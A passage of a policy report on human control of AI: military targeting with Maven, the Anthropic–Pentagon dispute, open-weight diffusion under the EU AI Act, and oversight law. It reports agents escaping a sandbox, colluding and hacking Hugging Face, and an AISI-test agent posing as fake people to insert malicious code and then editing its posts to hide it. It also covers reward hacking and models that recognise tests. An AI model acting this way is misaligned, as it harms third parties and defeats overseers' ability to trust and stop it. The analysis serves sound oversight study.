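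Military leaders also fear falling behind. Al-Monitor (2026) reports an argument made at a Palantir event that cutting the time between finding and hitting a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia has been developing a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western armies face. It also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, so Western armies are not yet losing to weapons that their own rules forbid.

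### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that in the first 24 hours, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The contractor Palantir built Maven, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map.

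AI models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to strike it, order the attack and watch the result. Analysts are responsible for checking the AI's labels. The language model was Anthropic's Claude, which can search documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Tech Brew reports that critics think human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp at this pace. But many people can review targets at the same time, so each review can take longer than 86 seconds. Twenty people working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes per target, and 100 people would have 72 minutes. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. However, if three people had to check every target in turn, the team of 20 would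 have less than five minutes per check.

The pace slowed later. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, saying that Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about one every four minutes. To judge whether people had effective control, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they rejected and how often they were right. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

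Directive 3000.09 probably does not require a senior review of Maven. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and even if Maven counted as part of one, it would be semi-autonomous because a person selects the targets. A tool that shapes thousands of decisions to use force can therefore be used without the Pentagon's most demanding check on autonomy, although other testing rules may cover it.

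### The school in Minab

Also on the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported deaths range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a military complex and stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base.

President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran for the school strike. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, a wider set of causes than the headline suggests. The cuts had fallen partly on the office meant to protect civilians. Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no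 evidence its software was at fault.

These explanations are compatible. Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it while staff trusted it too much (automation bias). Old images could also have misled even the most careful reviewer, because a picture taken before the building became a school would still show a military site. The United States made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when, by its own account, outdated maps led it to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

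More review time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for newer information. The staffing cuts may therefore matter as much as the software, since they removed people whose job was to find out where civilians were. Stanley, who did not discuss the school, argues that people and machines make fewer mistakes when they check each other than when either works alone. This is plausible, but both will miss an error in data they share.

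The Pentagon has been slow to explain the Iran school strike. Its inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, Newsweek reported. Until it does, nobody outside the department can check how much the reliance on AI contributed to the strike or whether the problem has been fixed.

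### Whether a supplier's contract can uphold human control

A company that sells AI to the military can write its own limits into the contract. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a renegotiation in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove these limits and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth ordered the department to label the company a "supply chain risk". According to CSIS, the label requires all Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

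Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, which does not hear appeals from California, upheld the label in a separate challenge. One judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

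Even a complete victory in court would not have preserved Anthropic's limits, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide AI for classified networks. Anthropic had some bargaining power while Claude was the only such model on those networks, and the military went on using Claude in the war after the dispute. But a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, has said the department will never again depend on a single model.

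The June memorandum turned this position into general policy. It prohibits any company from having the ability to disable or block an AI system on which US forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell (2026) reads the policy as directed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

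The government's side has a serious argument. Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a company's executives, answer for how a country fights. Soldiers could also die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. However, the government could accept a contractual limit on autonomous weapons without giving the supplier the ability to switch systems off.

Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. They prohibited weapons that act without human involvement, but Maven's users choose the targets. The company could also see little of how the military used its model. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

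### UN talks and the US-Chinese statements

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a single government can block one because members decide by consensus. Their 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American standard with the campaigners' but does not specify what a given context requires.

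In November 2025, 156 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution urging the negotiators to finish the elements of an agreement. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it. Under their mandate, the negotiators were to report to a review conference in November 2026. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for the 1997 landmine ban, but it would not bind the major military powers unless they joined.

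After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China wrote in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention weapons. Trump said that both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

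Both governments had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they put in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country loses much by promising this, because a few minutes of human thought are worth having before a nuclear launch. A similar promise about conventional weapons would slow each military more and be harder to check, since neither government lets the other watch its officers approve targets.

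Bessent's wording would also permit an officer to approve a list of 300 targets without opening the files, because the officer would still be involved in the decision. The service members who took part in the strike on Minab were likewise involved in the decision to strike.

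## Diffusion: whether the rules reach models outside the regulated companies

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Someone with a smaller budget can get around a developer's limits by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. Critics of human-control requirements see a general problem in such cases, because the requirements bind providers that a regulator can identify, but others can match those providers' best models within months. The requirements would then cover a shrinking share of capable systems, even if every regulated company obeyed them.

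The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them, so only some of its duties fall on model providers. The human oversight duties for high-risk systems still apply to an employer in Lyon that downloads its software. Diffusion mainly threatens the duties to contain a model's dangerous capabilities, because these fall on the model's provider, which can do little about how people use weights it has published.

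### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models in days. It counts from the first day when a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases fell in the same range, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

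The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An average is more informative than the figure on a release day. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

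These figures may understate how far open models lag behind. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more useful. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. As Raschka notes, companies also have unreleased models that are ahead of anything on sale, so the true lead of the best laboratories is longer than any of these estimates.

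Capability spreads within months, but whether it takes two months or ten matters to a regulator. The EU's AI Office may open formal proceedings this winter over the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, they would catch up with the closed models on sale in July before the office opened a case, whereas a ten-month lag would leave the office several months to act.

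### Running a model and training one

Falling costs speed up diffusion, but most of the dramatic figures are for running an existing model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs EUR 1,300 today would cost EUR 100 in a year and about EUR 8 in two. The cost of answering questions from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

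The price people pay to run models of a fixed quality falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold.

By contrast, training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for USD 2 an hour, the training run would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost about USD 8 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 1,700 chips.

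A hospital or someone working alone at home can't train a capable model, so the organisations that do are still few enough for a regulator to list. But if just one of them publishes its model's weights, everyone else can have the model for the cost of running it.

### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights is still covered by the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market, even if the download is free. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the website that hosts it. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

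Providers of such models must normally document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them. Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside it. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from all three duties, but must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

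The exemption applies only if anyone may use, change and pass on the model without paying, and if the weights are public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that permits only research does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The developer may sell optional support and prohibit particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

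Models that pose "systemic risk" do not qualify for the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model, even one with public weights, must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

This threshold measures effort, and developers now get more from the same effort. On Epoch AI's estimates, four prominent open-weight models released between August 2025 and January 2026 all fall below it:

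| Model | Estimated training operations | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GLM-4.7 (open) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

GPT-4 is well above the threshold, although all four of the newer models outperform it. More recent open-weight models may have crossed the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and it must adjust the threshold itself when technology requires it. Until the Commission does either, the developer of a free model like Kimi K2.5 has to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary.

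Even full duties have less effect once the weights are public. If the Commission orders a recall, the provider of an open-weight model can delete its own upload but not other people's copies.

### Models that other people have modified

Many people who download a model train it a little further, for example to teach it medical vocabulary or to stop it refusing requests. The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

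For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this test. It set the threshold high so that the many small firms that adapt models would not each have to document someone else's work. A modifier who crosses it normally has to document only the change and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

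Computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a change to a model is. Training a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks takes far less computing than teaching it to program. The Commission could still treat whoever makes such a change as a provider, since the underlying test refers to systemic risk and the one-third figure is only indicative. But a modifier who reads the guidelines would reasonably conclude that no duties apply.

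Some responsibility may fall on the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risks. This implies that a developer can foresee the effects of some smaller modifications. A developer that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model would therefore plausibly have to consider, before release, what the model could do once someone has removed its refusals.

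### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send a rival's model several million questions and train its own model on the answers, without obtaining the rival's weights. Under the AI Act, the company that develops the new model and places it on the EU market is its provider and has the usual duties, while the rival has no duties for the new model.

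The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

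An unnamed US official told Reuters in a November 2026 report that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag considerably by detecting and blocking mass questioning of their models. The effect would be smaller if distillation is only one factor, because Chinese developers would still have their own research.

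Distillation also weakens safeguards that a developer builds into a service. The developer may screen requests and suspend suspicious accounts, but these measures do not apply to a model that another company distils from the developer's own. Whether the new model has comparable protections depends on its own developer and the law that developer must obey.

### Services run from abroad

A company that lets Europeans use its model over the internet is placing the model on the EU market, wherever its servers are. Unless the open-source exemption applies, a provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office a contact who is subject to EU law. Mätzler, whose firm sells such representation, writes that the office assumed in its first information requests in August that providers had already appointed one.

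A developer can avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its market. If a European company then builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The duties therefore pass to a firm the regulator can reach, but that firm may know very little about how the developer trained the model. The Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use their system's output, so the employer in Lyon could not escape it by having an overseas contractor rank the CVs.

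The duties are harder to enforce than to assign. The Commission can fine a foreign developer, but collecting the money is harder when the company has no European office or revenue, and free models may bring in no revenue. The open-source exemption makes enforcement harder still, because it removes the duty to appoint a representative in some of the cases where one would be most useful.

There is little evidence yet on how Chinese developers will respond. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, but none was a Chinese developer of large models, according to Huxiu's article on Europe's "conditional need" for Chinese AI, *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can comply with the law in other ways. The article also suggests caution about courting the European market, since doing so might lead Beijing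 to restrict exports of model weights.

### One model in three places

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and first offers it only as an online service. The model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and appoint a representative in the EU. The company can also see suspicious use, close accounts and take the model offline. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), if the company markets its chatbot for every purpose without excluding high-risk ones, the chatbot itself may count as a high-risk system under the Commission's draft guidelines.

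The company then publishes the weights, and a hospital in Lyon downloads them to its own servers. The hospital trains the model further on its records, using 10^21 operations, and has it rank emergency patients by urgency. The further training used one thirty-thousandth of the original computing, too little to make the hospital the model's provider. But the hospital has built a system for emergency triage, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. It is both the provider and the deployer of that system, two roles that Nannini and colleagues note one organisation can hold.

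From December 2027 the hospital will therefore have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, assign trained staff to do so, and let a nurse move a patient up the list. If the software counts as a medical device, the rules for AI in regulated products would apply from August 2028. The Californian company keeps all its duties as the model's provider, but it cannot see what the hospital does or switch off the hospital's copy.

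Finally, someone working under a pseudonym downloads the same weights, uses 10^20 operations to remove the model's refusals and uploads the result. The change is far too small to make this person a provider under the one-third test. Anyone who runs the altered model for purely personal purposes has no deployer duties either, although criminal law still applies to what they do with it.

| | Online service | Hospital's copy | Altered copy |
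|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's developer** | Full duties, and can monitor and withdraw the model | Full duties, but cannot monitor or withdraw this copy | Duties only for the original model, including risks it should have foreseen |
| **Whoever runs it** | Duties depend on the use | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | None for personal use |
| **Who can stop it** | Developer | Hospital | Anyone holding a copy, but only their own |

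The duty to put a person in charge of decisions is as strong in the hospital as it would be with the online service. The developer, however, loses its power to intervene as soon as it publishes the weights, even before anyone alters them. The proposed shutdown duties assume that a developer can still stop its model.

The duties also apply again if an organisation starts using the altered copy. A second hospital that adopts it for triage must meet the same oversight requirements as the first, even though it cannot identify who last modified the model.

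### Organisations that use the models

Diffusion weakens human control to the extent that capable systems outside the law make important decisions, although much of the worry about it concerns the number of such systems. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices make most of the decisions that human-control requirements cover. Regulators can locate these organisations, and the AI Act binds them whichever model they use.

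Open models are spreading in these organisations. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly adopt them for repetitive automation, while closed models may keep a lead where developers can learn directly from users' feedback. Sorting applications and checking insurance claims are repetitive tasks. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. An inspector would not need Alibaba's cooperation to check whether a company using AI has given its overseers enough time and authority.

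This reply is strong when the harm comes from a careless decision about a person. However, organisations that download a model may find it harder to meet their duties. An overseer needs to know the system's limits, but the developer of an exempt open model does not have to document them for the companies that build on it. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish basic information about the model's capabilities and limitations, though this may not show how the model handles career breaks or chest pain.

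The reply is much weaker when the harm is intentional. A criminal who uses a modified model to break into a hospital's network will not appoint an overseer, so control over that kind of misuse has to come from somewhere other than the user.

### Chips and hosting as points of control

Large models need a lot of hardware, which gives governments another way to reach them. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the size of Amazon Ergo, takes up about 550 gigabytes even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. A good consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 18 cards. So most people who want to use such a model will pay a hosting company to run it.

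Hosting companies are easier to find than their customers. A law could require hosts to check who rents large amounts of computing power and to suspend customers who use it for attacks, much as banks must check for money laundering. The AI Act imposes no such duty. Hosts could also screen requests to an altered copy of a model, to enforce limits that the copy itself has lost.

Control over hosting gives less protection as smaller models improve. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, then once open-weight models of any size match a given capability, control over hosting delays its private use by months. It limits the scale of misuse for longer, because one graphics card can do only a small fraction of a data centre's work.

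Controls on chips work better against training than against use. Under the assumptions above, training Kimi K2.5 in 100 days would take about 1,700 data-centre chips. Training GPT-5 in the same time would take about 19,000, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips can slow a developer that needs thousands of them, but it can do almost nothing about someone who needs 18 graphics cards to run an existing model.

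### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that people who download it have less to misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

Moonshot gave up some performance to make the model safer, although competition gave it a reason not to and nobody could have recalled the weights later. But the model still scored 81%, up from the previous model's 33%. The removal took 9.5 points, or about a sixth, off what would have been a 57.5-point rise. A model very good at programming can probably work out much of what it has not read about breaking into computers. Removal may work better for subjects that rely more on specialised facts, such as how to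 grow a particular pathogen.

People who download the model can also try to put the knowledge back by training it on material about cyberattacks, much of which is public. This takes more skill and effort than removing refusals, and the difficulty would stop some people but not a well-organised group. The Commission could press developers of models with systemic risk to keep such knowledge out of them, under the developers' duty to reduce risks, but doing so is voluntary for models below the threshold.

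### What open release offers in return

Restricting open weights would have drawbacks, including for human control. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of uses that commercial services had neglected. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model together with its data and training code.

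Open models can also be cheaper. Huxiu reports that the software company Lindy cut its AI running costs by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. A company could use such savings to pay for human reviewers, though nothing obliges it to.

A local copy of the model has advantages for oversight at the hospital in Lyon. Patients' records stay on the hospital's own servers, and its engineers can test the model as much as they like. The provider of an online service can replace the model overnight, but a local copy changes only when the hospital changes it, so what the nurses have learned about its mistakes stays true.

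The provider's government can also cut off the service. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Claude Fable 5 briefly went offline around the world. The administration later lifted the controls, but Huxiu describes the episode as a main reason for European companies' interest in Chinese open-weight models. A hospital running its own copy of such a model would have kept its triage system during the outage, but the developer would also have been unable to switch that copy off if it had discovered a dangerous fault.

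## Systems that act against their designers' intent, and laws that require a way to stop them

Being able to switch off a dangerous model helps only if someone notices the danger in time. Noticing it is difficult when training has taught the model to do something that neither its designers nor its overseers expected.

### Scoring well and missing the purpose

Developers train many AI systems with rewards. The system tries different actions, a program called a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score stands in for what the developer wants, and optimisation pressure pushes the system towards a high score even where the two differ.

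OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a well-known example from a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets, and a program trained to maximise those points learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a boat finishes in two minutes and hits 20 targets worth 10 points each, scoring 200. A boat that circles three targets, hitting all of them every five seconds, would score 720 in the same time, so training favours circling.

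Researchers call this reward hacking. A boat circling instead of racing is easy to spot, but other shortcuts look like success. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. A grader that checks only the finished product can't distinguish this from software the agent wrote itself.

### How a system can pass its assessment and still escape control

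The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to assess them before sale. But an assessor can find only behaviour that someone thought to look for or that the system happened to show. If training has produced other behaviour, the system can pass the assessment and later act in ways that its overseer doesn't recognise or can't stop, even if the provider has complied with the law in good faith.

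One objection is that the law does not depend on predicting every fault. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies and halt the system, and a stop button works whatever caused the problem. This objection holds for software that ranks job applicants, because it produces a list and takes no further action until the recruiter acts.

This answer is weaker for agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that the usual models of oversight assume identifiable points at which a person can step in. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and turning down requests. If she approves every action, the agent saves her little or no work, but if she only reviews a monthly summary, she may learn too late that it has been telling journalists about unpublished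 work.

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do more of her work beforehand, by giving the agent rules, priorities and conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the rules. They think this arguably fits Article 14, and they would combine it with the power to intervene while the agent works.

They also accept that an agent may misunderstand its rules or fail to follow them. Optimisation pressure makes failure to follow them more likely, since training may teach the agent to get around a rule that keeps it from a high score. Limits that don't rely on the agent's cooperation, such as denying it access to confidential files, are safer, but even these can fail if the agent is good at breaking into computers.

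### Models that recognise tests

A test shows how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment.

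Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and misbehaves in 3% of all test runs. The assessor sees the same 3% whether or not suspicion affects the model's behaviour. If it has no effect, the model should misbehave about 3% of the time in similar situations in real use. But if the model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all the misbehaviour falls in the remaining 10% of test runs, where the rate is 30%.

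A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. If it mistakes real people for characters in an exercise, it may treat them in ways it otherwise wouldn't. In both cases the assessment is weaker evidence of how the system will behave after release, and a regulator who relies on the provider's documents is relying on that weaker evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, because it wanted to measure their maximum capability. It had also tried to isolate them from the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes OpenAI as telling the models to hack, but not to "leave the building".

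The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks found ways to contact each other and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board they used and that 700 joined the attack.

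Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. They had inferred from public material about the test that the grader would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so their attack on another company could not have improved their scores.

Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but carried on after one of the others posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. A developer relying on the model's good judgement would therefore have got different results from different copies of it.

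The main model behind the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. The conditions were also unusual. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what can happen inside a laboratory than of what customers are likely to see.

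### A Claude model in a UK government test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different kind of failure, in which no model had to escape because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Across ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

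In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is hard to generalise from, because some later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

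AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. The behaviour is therefore harder to explain as a simple misunderstanding.

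### Whether European law covers an unreleased model

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. A test that was supposed to stay inside the laboratory fits the definition poorly, even though it had real effects.

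OpenAI's prototype therefore seems to fall within the exemption. The exemption may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. If the Commission treats that model as already on the EU market, OpenAI has continuing duties to assess and reduce its risks, and the Commission could argue that those duties cover the company's internal use of the model.

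The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. They must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that a model was involved.

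OpenAI made its public disclosure one day after it connected its agents to the break-in, so a five-day deadline would have changed little. The code is also voluntary and cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act exempts. The code would be most useful when a company is developing a model for release and signs of trouble appear early.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 applies to models that a company uses only internally. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the largest developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. Counsel Stack's copy of the law shows that an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

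The obstacle was the definition of a reportable incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. But the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. It is arguable whether a test of hacking skills is such an evaluation. A state official told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

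California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation of the incident. It is also unclear whether ordinary hacking law applies, because that depends on intent. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that a person must "knowingly hack a website" for the law to apply. OpenAI did not plan to attack Hugging Face, and a model cannot be put on trial.

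A narrow definition has some advantages. If companies had to report each time an agent tried a forbidden shortcut in testing, the state office would probably learn little from most of the reports, and companies might test less if every bad result created legal trouble. But without a duty to report, the public learns about an incident only when the company or the victim chooses to disclose it. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not mean their models have never escaped.

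OpenAI has asked for a stricter law. It wants developers to monitor their models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That description fits the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover the malicious code in the British test, because the agent was trying to corrupt a public project rather than steal secrets.

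Legislators want to review SB 53 less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the computing power developers may devote to AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research.

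### From the stop button to SB 1047

The stop button in Article 14 is for the person, such as a nurse or recruiter, who oversees a high-risk system. It was not designed for a laboratory running hundreds of copies of an experimental model at once. Shutdown duties for developers are meant to cover that case.

California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than USD 100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and fully, including the training run and any copies the developer controlled. The bill also required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Its successor, SB 53, omits the shutdown and audit requirements.

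State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. The bill's requirements began with training, so they would have applied to the unreleased prototype if it cost enough to train. It plausibly did, since OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

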